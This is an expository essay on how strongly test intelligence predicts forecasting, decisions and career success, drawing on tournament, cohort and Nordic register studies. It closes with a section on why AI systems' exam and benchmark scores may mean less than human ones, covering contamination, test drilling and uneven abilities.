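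Ability, knowledge and open-mindedness together accounted for about 10% of the variance in forecasting accuracy, and training and teamwork for about 12%. Together with updating and time spent, these factors accounted for 41%. Training and teamwork presumably didn't make anyone more intelligent, so forecasting skill can improve without a change in test intelligence. This doesn't show separability in the strongest sense, because everyone who received the training was already able.

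The correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy also fell as the tournament went on, from 0.22 for the first 50 questions to 0.10 for the last 50. Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice may reduce the advantage of intelligence, at least among people who are all above average. This would fit the weaker link between ability and skill among ranked chess players. However, the later questions were different and may have depended less on the kind of reasoning Raven's measures.

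### One-hour tests of forecasting ability

Tournaments take months to show who forecasts well, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to tell. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, compared traits measured by tests that forecasters took before two seasons of a tournament, and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. In a talk, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) reported that past accuracy was a better predictor than any other factor. But past accuracy can be measured only after the events have happened.

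Himmelstein and a larger group then developed an hour-long test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that it explains 75% of the variance in how accurately people forecast a wide variety of events. The test includes forecasting questions, so this figure doesn't show how much intelligence alone explains. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes how people answer these questions with five increasing numbers. For example, someone predicting the price of oil might give a price it is very unlikely to fall below, a price it is very unlikely to exceed, and three in between. People who are good at such forecasts tend to be good at other forecasts, so these questions should predict accuracy well.

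According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter post with the same title as the paper, the useful short reasoning tasks in the test measure how well people continue patterns, reason about probabilities and apply decision rules. The paper singles out sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning, which combines a base rate with new evidence. Both helped predict accuracy even after the researchers controlled for more traditional measures of intelligence.

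The cab problem requires the same reasoning, and so do many political forecasts. For example, a forecaster who sees large protests against a leader should also consider how rarely such leaders lose power.

These tasks are similar to intelligence tests. Continuing a number sequence, for example, is a common IQ question. As with MicroDYN, a task may improve the prediction only because the other tests measured intelligence too narrowly. It could also measure a skill that people learn, since the tournament's training covered base rates and improved forecasts.

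According to the newsletter, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, so a low score is more informative than a high one. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) work on the same problem with tests that adapt to the person taking them.

### Predicting one's own survival

Tournament forecasters are volunteers who enjoy predicting world politics. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, studied a more representative group of 3,946 people over 50 in England. Between 2002 and 2019, interviewers had repeatedly asked them how likely they were to live to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. They had also taken memory, number and language tests, which Dawson combined into an IQ score.

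Dawson compared their answers with official life tables, which give the share of people of the same age and sex who will reach a given age. If a man of 65 put his chance of reaching 80 at 70% and the table gave 60%, his error was 10 percentage points. A heavy smoker who gives a lower figure than the table may be right, so Dawson adjusted for lifestyle, health and how long people's parents had lived. After these adjustments, the average error was about 18 points. He did not check how long the people actually lived.

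Dolan (2025) reports in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* that errors were nearly 20% smaller for each additional standard deviation of IQ. People with low scores made larger errors in both directions, optimistic and pessimistic, and their answers varied more from one interview to the next. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) reports that errors in the lowest 2.5% of the population by IQ were more than twice as large as in the highest 2.5%. ZME Science's *High IQ people are strikingly better at forecasting the future* puts the errors at over 26% for the lowest group and about 12% for the highest.

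The figure of nearly 20% matches Dawson's genetic analysis. A direct comparison of people's test scores gives a fall of only about 10%.

He used genes because comparing test scores with forecasts directly can't show whether intelligence improves the forecasts. Richer people, for example, may both do better on tests and hear more about health from their doctors. But wealth can't change the genes a person was born with. Researchers have identified many genetic variants that are slightly more common among people with high IQs, and add up a person's variants to get a polygenic score. If people with higher polygenic scores also make better forecasts, intelligence may be the reason.

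Mendelian randomisation estimates the effect of IQ on forecast errors by dividing the genes' effect on errors by their effect on IQ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people whose polygenic score is one standard deviation higher have an IQ 0.2 standard deviations higher and make errors 4% smaller. If the genes improve forecasts only by raising IQ, then raising IQ by a full standard deviation makes errors about 20% smaller (4 ÷ 0.2).

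It requires three assumptions:

- The polygenic score must really be related to IQ, which researchers can check.
- Nothing else may link the score to forecasts. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, but this makes the score random only among children of the same parents. Across families, parents with high scores may also provide more books and better schools. Dawson adjusted for ancestry and for the parents' education and occupation, but such adjustments are never complete.
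- The genes must not affect forecasts by any route other than intelligence. Variants that make people more careful or more interested in their health would break this rule.

If the second or third assumption fails, the genetic estimate could be too high, which might explain why it is about twice the direct one. Errors in measuring IQ could also explain the gap, because they lower the direct estimate but not the genetic one. Some people may say 50% to mean they have no idea. When Dawson allowed for answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, the genetic estimate fell to about 14%. The evidence for some causal effect is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

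Inflation forecasts show a similar pattern. In *IQ, Expectations, and Choice*, D'Acunto, Hoang and colleagues (2019) found that forecast errors fell steadily as IQ rose in a large, representative group of Finnish men. This held for verbal as well as quantitative IQ, so skill with numbers is probably not the whole explanation.

### From a forecast to a decision

Forecasting probably depends on test intelligence more than most practical tasks do, because it requires reasoning much like that in intelligence tests. The raw tournament correlation of 0.23 doesn't show this by itself, since many correlations between ability and supervisors' ratings are at least as high. But it comes from an unusually able group, which probably lowers it.

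A forecast is only part of a decision. Two homeowners may agree that their street has a 2% chance of flooding this year, but insurance matters more to the one who has no savings. The Brier score treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas in most decisions one mistake does more harm than the other. Mellers and colleagues point out that intelligence analysts also change their threshold for raising an alarm depending on the last mistake they were blamed for. Critics accused them of missing the signs before the attacks of September 2001, and then of seeing weapons in Iraq that did not exist. In a tournament, someone else also decides which questions are worth asking.

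People may also fail to act on their own forecasts. Dawson told Dolan about early results from a study with his student Yuyuan Wang on saving for retirement. People with high IQs invested more if they expected to live longer, as one would expect. Among people with low IQs, how long they expected to live was unrelated to how much they saved. They may not have connected the two, or they may have had too little spare money to act on their expectations.

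## Gifted children, olympiad contestants, top earners and famous failures

The most accurate forecasters in the tournament scored only a little higher on Raven's matrices than the others. That is normal when two traits correlate imperfectly: people who stand out on one usually stand out less on the other. This alone can make brilliant people seem to lack judgement.

Suppose test scores and the quality of people's decisions both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5. A woman has a test score 3 standard deviations above average, higher than about 99.9% of people. Her expected decision score is 3 × 0.5, or 1.5 standard deviations above average. People with her test score vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. These two numbers give her chances:

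| Quality of decisions | Chance for this woman | Chance for people in general |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | 96% | 50% |
| At least 3 standard deviations above average | 4% | 0.13% |
| At least 1 standard deviation below average | 0.2% | 16% |

She is about 30 times as likely as other people to be an exceptional decision-maker, but she probably isn't one. She is also very unlikely to decide badly.

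Even if the correlation between test scores and decision quality is as high as 0.5, someone whose decisions are 3 standard deviations above average has an expected test score only 1.5 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 122. A study of outstandingly successful people should find that most are clever and few are geniuses. The real correlation is uncertain, and the calculation assumes that the relationship is the same at the extremes as in the middle.

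### How selection makes two talents look opposed

Universities choose mathematics professors for their mathematics, and boards choose company directors largely for their judgement. Suppose each group averages 3 standard deviations above the population mean in the talent it was chosen for. If the two talents have a correlation of 0.5 in the population, each group will average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in the other talent. In a comparison of the two groups, the better mathematicians will therefore be the worse decision-makers, even though people who are better at mathematics tend to have better judgement in the population as a whole.

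Studying only famous people can mislead in the same way as studying only students admitted on exam marks and good sense combined. In a city of 100,000 adults, about 2,300 will be more than 2 standard deviations above average on tests, and about 2,300 will be that far above average at making decisions. If the correlation between the two abilities is 0.5, about 400 people will be in both groups. If the local newspaper writes only about people in at least one group, everyone it covers who is not outstanding on tests will be outstanding at decisions, compared with only 18% of those who are outstanding on tests. But in the city as a whole, outstanding test-takers are about nine times as likely as everyone else to be outstanding at decisions.

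Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing people by one measure and then recording how all of them turn out, including those who never become famous.

### Gifted children and olympiad contestants

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, gave the SAT to children of about 12 or 13 because most school tests are too easy to separate exceptional children from very good ones. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13. By middle age, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. These rates are far higher than in the general population, but most participants held neither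 kind of position.

A review by Robertson, Smeets, Lubinski and Benbow, which Stewart-Williams quotes in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, rejects the belief that ability stops mattering once it is high enough. Even among adolescents in the top 1% for quantitative reasoning, later achievement depended on how able they were and on their balance of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability. The top 1% covers a wide range, and the gap between IQs of 135 and 160 is as large as the gap between the average and the edge of the top 5%.

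*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020), a larger study, followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six high school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

About 22% of the contestants later earned a doctorate in mathematics. After adjusting for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point went with:

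- a chance of a doctorate in mathematics one percentage point higher
- 2.6% more publications in mathematics
- 4.3% more citations of those publications
- a chance of winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, 0.03 percentage points higher

Points on the hardest olympiad problems predicted more than points on the easier ones. Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from ten leading mathematics departments.

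These results are only indirect evidence about practical decisions, because olympiad and research problems are both mathematical. The study does show that skill at set problems predicts success at less well-defined ones. As Agarwal and Gaule point out, an olympiad problem always has a solution, and contestants must find it quickly, without books or help. A research mathematician has to choose which problem to work on and may spend years on one that has no solution.

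A contestant's home country also made a large difference. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than equally scoring contestants from high-income countries, about the same as the effect of 16 olympiad points. They also published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations. Worse universities at home may explain part of this. Some contestants may also have chosen better-paid work, which would lower their mathematical output but could be a good decision for someone with a family to support.

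### Swedish chief executives

Researchers can also start from people who have succeeded and look up their earlier test scores. Sweden is well suited to this because for decades the army tested nearly all young men at about 18. The intelligence test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist interviewed each man and rated what economists call noncognitive ability, which includes qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

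Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched these records with the later careers of 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom had run a company. The table shows where the median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) ranked among all the men.

| Measure | Share of men he ranked above |
|---|---|
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
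| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

The median chief executive was much further ahead in income than in ability. Fewer than one in five were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues estimated the weight of each trait in predicting who became a chief executive: 58% for noncognitive ability, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. By these weights, a centimetre of height counted almost as much as one IQ point.

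These chief executives' scores are about what a correlation of 0.3 between ability and income would produce. Someone who earns more than 99.9% of people would be about 3.1 standard deviations above average on a bell curve of income ranks. A man who beats 83% of people on a test is about 0.95 standard deviations above average, and dividing 0.95 by 3.1 gives 0.31. The same calculation gives about 0.45 for noncognitive ability. These figures are rough because boards don't choose chief executives by income, but they show that top earners can have unremarkable scores even when ability and income are linked in the whole population.

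High ability was also far from enough to make someone chief executive of a large company. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. About 18,000 of them worked in management, over 100 times the number of men who ran large companies. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many managers simply didn't want the top job, and mention experience, connections and luck as other possible reasons.

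Among the chief executives, the three traits explained about 9% of the variance in pay. Range restriction probably lowers this figure, because all these men had already reached the top of a company.

Pay reflects a board's opinion of an executive, which may differ from how well he makes decisions. Adams and colleagues therefore also studied chief executives who had moved between firms, to see whether certain policies and results followed them. The traits explained at most about 3% of the differences between executives in these policies and results. More intelligent chief executives made more acquisitions and borrowed more, and their firms had slightly worse operating performance. The researchers suspect that struggling firms look for abler leaders, which would make ability seem harmful. The link with performance could also be chance, since it was barely statistically significant and was one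 of 18 they tested. A firm's profits depend on much besides its leader, so the study gives little evidence about whether intelligence helps chief executives make good decisions.

### Do the highest earners score higher?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the army test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. It seemed to show that ability stops rising with pay well before the top. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2%, according to Linköping University (2023).

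The result for occupational prestige was similar but weaker. *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* (Hedrih, 2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability.

Keuschnigg and colleagues expected a plateau because they think extreme success depends on family resources and luck. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the model behind this idea, which Denrell and Liu published in 2012. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has 100 exceptionally able people and 10,000 moderately able ones. Well-paid jobs depend mainly on ability, so 60% of the exceptional people get one, compared with 1% of the moderate ones, for totals of 60 and 100. Huge fortunes depend almost entirely on luck, so 2% of the exceptional people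 get one, compared with 1% of the moderate ones, for totals of 2 and 100. The people with fortunes are therefore less able on average than those with well-paid jobs, even though ability improved the odds of getting either.

The model shows that luck could cause a plateau, but data from neighbouring countries cast doubt on whether one exists. In an early draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish army tests and earnings. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish results looked almost the same. Within the top tenth, men's average ability in Finland kept rising with earnings, and rose faster nearer the top.

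Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later added Norway and studied more than 350,000 men in each country. Cowen (2024) quotes their finding that the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings in *IQ matters more at the very top*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. According to the post, some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest-scoring men were among the top earners.

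The steeper rise in ability doesn't show that ability has more influence among the highest earners, though Cowen's title suggests it does. Earnings differ far more between the 90th percentile and the top 1% than between the 80th percentile and the 90th. Ability should therefore rise more over that higher range even if its link with earnings is equally strong everywhere. The table compares Terviö's figures with those we would expect if ability and earnings ranks both followed bell curves and correlated at 0.4.

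| Position in earnings | Average ability percentile in Finland | Expected with a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 68 | 65 |
| Top 1% | 80 | 78 |

The upper part of the Finnish curve is thus close to what a moderate correlation would produce. The lower part fits less well, because average ability hardly changes among the lowest-paid 40%. Terviö thinks the records mix different kinds of people at the very bottom. For example, an engineer who works abroad without telling the Finnish authorities appears to earn nothing.

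### Why Sweden looks different

One possible explanation is the test's cap on scores. The Swedish army reported results on a scale from 1 to 9, and a 9 covers everyone in about the top 4%. If most high earners scored 9, their average could not rise much further, however much their abilities differed.

The scale's low ceiling does not explain the plateau. The average levels off at a score of about 7, one standard deviation above the mean, which leaves plenty of room for it to rise. Finland's army used a nine-point scale too, and Terviö got nearly the same curve with it as with a much finer measure. He also found that the share of men with the highest score rose to 29% among the top 1% of earners in Finland, while in Sweden it was flat above the 90th earnings percentile and fell steeply above the 97th. A low ceiling could not cause that fall, because it only hides differences among the men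 who reach it.

Chance is not a good explanation either. The Swedish top 1% contained only about 590 men, but an average based on 590 people is usually accurate to within about 0.1 standard deviations. An error that size could account for the slight dip at the very top, but it is too small to hide the rise of about half a standard deviation that a correlation of 0.4 would produce between the 90th percentile and the top 1%.

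persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, suggests that the Swedish men were at an earlier stage of their careers, about 32 years old, when highly educated men have not yet reached their full earnings. This seems to be a mistake. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) quotes the Swedish paper's description of its sample, which covers 11 years of each man's earnings centred on the age of 40. Terviö chose ages 35 to 45 to match.

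Differences in the data remain possible:

- Business owners can often take their profits as capital income instead of wages. If Swedish records leave out more of this income, some of the most successful men will appear further down.
- Swedish men took the test before military service, and Finnish men took it in their first weeks as soldiers. Young Swedes who later became rich may have tried less hard. Terviö raises this possibility but has no evidence for it.
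- The Swedish researchers started with 670,203 men who had joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003 and ended with 59,387. A filter that removes ten men in every eleven could change who counts as a top earner. Terviö's strictest sample still had 336,000 men.

The Finnish records replace each wage in the top 1% with the median for that group, which hides differences among the top earners. This would tend to flatten the Finnish curve, so it can't be why the curve rises.

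In the study of Swedish chief executives, those running small companies had an average cognitive ability about half a standard deviation above the population mean. The average for those running large companies was about two thirds of a standard deviation higher than that. The median small-company chief executive earned more than 87% of the population, and the median large-company one more than 99.9%. So within this occupation, ability kept rising across the range of earnings where Keuschnigg and colleagues found a plateau.

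Both findings could be right if the mix of occupations changes with income. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives of large companies had slightly lower cognitive ability than equally well-paid doctors, lawyers and engineers. If engineers and doctors are common near the 90th percentile of income and businessmen near the top, average ability could stay flat overall even though abler people earn more within each occupation. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery.

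Even a real plateau would be better evidence about pay than about decisions, because people can have good reasons to choose lower-paid work. The University of Amsterdam (2023) also notes that the study covered only men in one country and only cognitive skills.

### Whether more ability ever hurts

A plateau would mean that extra ability stops helping. A stronger claim is that very high ability does harm, for example because exceptionally clever people overthink simple choices or can't make themselves understood.

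In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested whether high ability can become a disadvantage, using four representative studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain from youth. People with higher ability did better on most measures of education, work, health and social life. On the other measures, ability made almost no difference. They found no point beyond which extra ability stopped helping or became harmful.

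Representative samples contain few people with extremely high scores, so a problem that affects only one person in 10,000 could go unnoticed. In their Swedish study of chief executives, Adams and colleagues split the highest-scoring men into four groups, each about 1% of the population, and found no drop in pay among the cleverest. The olympiad study covers even higher scorers, and the highest scorers among them did best. However, it measured only success in mathematics, so it would not show harm to the contestants' finances or marriages.

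### Newton, Long-Term Capital Management and Jim Simons

Isaac Newton is the best-known example of a genius who made a bad decision about money. In 1720, shares in the South Sea Company, a British trading company that had taken over much of the government's debt, rose from about £130 in January to nearly £1,000 in the summer. They were below £200 by the end of the year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko studied Newton's surviving financial records and found that Newton bought early, sold at a large profit in the spring, then bought back in at much higher prices and lost heavily in the crash.

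Newton presumably sold because he thought the price too high, yet a few weeks later he paid far more for the same shares. He may have found it unbearable to watch other people get rich, but his reasons are not on record. The mistake was not one of arithmetic, and thousands of investors with no gift for mathematics made it too. Thomas Guy, a bookseller, sold in time and used the money to found a London hospital.

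Newton was also a capable administrator. From 1696 he worked at the Royal Mint, where he helped replace England's worn silver coins and energetically pursued counterfeiters. His work there weakens any argument that uses his share dealings to prove that mathematicians lack practical sense.

Long-Term Capital Management, an American investment fund, failed in a different way. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing financial options. The fund looked for pairs of similar assets with slightly different prices. If one government bond cost $100 and a nearly identical one cost $99, the fund would buy the cheaper bond, bet against the other, and profit when the prices converged. Because such gaps are small, it borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. At the start of 1998, it held more than $25 of assets for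 every dollar of its own money, so a 4% loss on those assets would wipe out the fund's own money.

In August 1998, Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and frightened investors around the world moved their money into the safest and most easily traded assets. Many of the fund's price gaps widened at once. The fund lost more than $4 billion within a few months, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded a group of banks to rescue it with $3.6 billion.

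Many of the trades might have paid off for someone who could wait. The fund couldn't wait because it had borrowed too much, on the mistaken assumption that so many different bets would not go wrong at the same time. The partners calculated skillfully within a model but misjudged how badly the model could fail, much like the Pentagon official with his two curves. But the fund's failure resulted from group decisions made by experienced traders as well as economists.

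Jim Simons is a counterexample. He was a geometer who ran the mathematics department at Stony Brook University before he founded Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm that hired mathematicians and physicists instead of Wall Street traders. Gregory Zuckerman's biography, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts the average return of its main fund at 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. Thirty years of such returns were almost certainly not luck. However, Simons and the fund that failed in 1998 are both famous because of how they turned out, and his methods suited markets where a computer could test thousands of small bets.

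Stories like these can't show how strongly test intelligence is linked to good decisions, because almost any correlation would produce some of them. The table shows how many people in a country of 100 million adults would be at least 3 standard deviations above average on tests and at least 1 standard deviation below average at making decisions.

| Correlation between tests and decisions | Brilliant test-takers who decide badly |
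|---|---|
| 0 | 21,000 |
| 0.3 | 2,600 |
| 0.5 | 170 |
| 0.6 | 17 |

Three or four famous cases are compatible with every row of the table. Newton may not belong in it, since one disastrous investment doesn't make someone a bad decision-maker in general. To estimate the correlation from the South Sea crash, a researcher would need test scores and trading records for all the investors, not just the famous ones. Finland has such records for modern investors, and the men with higher scores traded better.

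## Whether exam scores mean the same for an AI system as for a person

The studies of hospital doctors, Finnish investors and American bank customers all compared people's test scores with what the same people did elsewhere. Their results can support predictions about other people. When an AI system passes a professional exam, many observers make a similar prediction about the system:

1. People who pass this exam can usually do the job.
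2. The system has passed the exam.
3. So the system can probably do the job.

The link between passing an exam and being able to do the job comes from data on people, so a pass alone doesn't show that an AI system can do it. That inference works only if a pass is as good a sign of wider ability in the system as it is in a person.

### What examiners can take for granted

An exam covers only a small part of a job, so its designers look for questions that can stand in for the rest. In Communications of the ACM, the learning scientist Jeremy Roschelle explains that designers try out a large bank of questions on a sample of students and keep those that separate stronger students from weaker ones. They also check whether exam scores correlate with other measures of the same people's performance. Because all of these data come from people, they don't show that the questions separate better AI systems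 from worse ones, or that a high-scoring system can do anything besides answer exam questions.

Test designers can also leave out skills that every candidate has. Suppose a city gives would-be taxi drivers a written test on its streets. The test has no question about recognising a red light, because every candidate can do that. A computer program with a street map would get full marks and still be unable to drive.

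An AI system's passing exam score can mean less than a person's if the system has already seen the questions, if its developers drilled it on that kind of problem, or if it lacks abilities that human candidates share.

### Questions the system has seen before

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If this text includes an exam's questions and answers, a model may reproduce an answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Researchers call this contamination.

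An early example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested it on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and reported the results in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. It regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Easy problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week, so it had probably memorised solutions. When they entered a problem's title, GPT-4 even produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

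Outsiders can rarely check the training data. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, cites a 2024 review of 30 prominent models, which found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for indirect signs of contamination in a well-known benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers score AI systems. This one, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in three ways:

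- They searched the web for 513 of the questions. For 13.8%, the results contained much of the question's wording as well as the correct answer.
- They had GPT-4o reword another 100 questions, for example by describing a person or event instead of naming it. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%.
- They hid a wrong answer option or a word in each of the 513 questions and asked the models to fill the gap. By this test, they flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

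The figure of 72.5% is probably much too high. The models filled in 47.4% of the missing words, but a reader who has never seen a sentence can often guess a missing word from the rest of it. They also reproduced 14.2% of the hidden wrong answers exactly, which is stronger evidence that they had seen the questions before, because a wrong answer could usually be almost anything, though some wrong answers are easy to guess, such as a fourth option after 2, 4 and 8.

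The fall in accuracy is a more direct sign that scores depend on familiar wording, but its size is uncertain. GPT-4o was the only model whose accuracy didn't fall on the reworded questions, and it had written them. If it made some questions vaguer or introduced mistakes, the other models could have done worse without having memorised anything. The study's tables also give different average falls, 7.0 percentage points by model and 11.5 by subject. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options, so the researchers may have had trouble reading its answers. They estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and a fixed 0.4 rather than measuring it.

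Contamination probably inflates scores on old public benchmarks, but it can't explain all of AI systems' exam performance. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

### Drilling for the test

A system can also do well on new questions because its developers have drilled it on thousands of similar ones. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs another AI company, described two students in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025). One practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the student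 who practised less to have the better career. Sutskever thinks AI models are like the first student but even more heavily drilled, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find, plus generated variations.

Suppose a programming contest score is the sum of general programming skill and gains from drilling. One student, who has drilled heavily, scores 40 for skill and 50 for drilling, while another scores 80 for skill and 10 for drilling. Both get 90, but the second is much better suited to a job that depends on general skill. Among people, the score seldom misleads this badly because few can spend 10,000 hours on one kind of test, but developers can give an AI system far more practice than that.

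Sutskever thinks this can happen without any intention to cheat. Developers choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. They want good results on release day, so they take ideas from the benchmarks. He suggests this may be why models that do well on hard tests can still fail at simple things. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

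The comparison is only an analogy, and Sutskever's account of what companies do is partly hearsay. Olympiad contestants also train hard, yet their scores predicted their success in mathematical research years later, so drilling doesn't make human scores worthless. Patel suggests that developers could train models on a wider range of tasks, including those that need judgement. Training that covered enough of a job would teach a model the job as well as the test.

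### What human candidates bring with them

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. The figure was probably too high. In an analysis reported in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, MIT doctoral student Eric Martínez put the score below the 70th percentile. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, GPT-4 struggled most with the essays, which Martínez considers closer to a lawyer's daily work.

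Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, which would hold even if the original figure were right, is that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. The questions resemble each other more than they resemble real cases, and the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the law, which language models are good at. The exam is narrow for human candidates too, but they also have abilities it doesn't test. A new lawyer can remember what a client told her last week, notice that he is avoiding a subject and ask a colleague for help. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather study how well professionals work with the help of AI. Although GPT-4 is now an old model, their objection still applies because it concerns the exam.

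In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that tests for people rest on unstated assumptions, for example that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. She adds that a person who has one skill is often good at similar ones, while AI systems can do very well on one problem and fail at another much like it.

One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The models they tested did much worse on such problems than on the originals. A child might also subtract the five small kiwis, but hardly anyone who can do advanced mathematics would.

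A system can give right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell describes an image classifier that accurately distinguished malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions beside one. A dermatologist would not learn this rule, so nobody writing an exam for dermatologists would think to test for it.

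Sutskever suspects models may also lack something that helps people make decisions. He recalls a case much like EVR's, in which a man stopped feeling emotion after brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. He suggests that people use emotions to judge along the way whether a plan is going well, and says it isn't obvious that a model can learn to do the same from training on text. This is speculation, and the loss of emotion is only one of several explanations for such patients' difficulty with decisions.

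### How closely benchmark scores go together

AI models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. If each benchmark measured only how much a model had practised that kind of problem, a high score on one would reveal little about the others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. All 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82, compared with 0.61 in Spearman's table of schoolboys' results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives averages of 0.56 and 0.73 from earlier studies. There are exceptions, such as a programming benchmark and a harder version of MMLU that correlated at only 0.04 in Krakauer's data.

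A single factor accounts for most of the differences between models. It explained 90% of the variance among 19 models in Krakauer's data and 75% among 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Krakauer also cites a 2024 study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which it explained 66%. In people, a single factor usually explains 40% to 60%.

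Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, were often as similar as rankings on benchmarks of the same ability. A reasoning benchmark may therefore not measure reasoning in particular. Sometimes the format of the questions affected the rankings more than their subject did, so the scores may partly reflect a shared skill with that format. What the scores have in common also doesn't extend to safety benchmarks, which test for things such as bias and whether a model refuses harmful requests. Rankings on those often differed greatly, even between benchmarks of the same thing.

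### One capability score from 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They assume that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a number a for how steeply results on that benchmark rise with capability:

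result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The formula predicts a score of 50% for a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a steepness of 4, the formula predicts 12% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-5.

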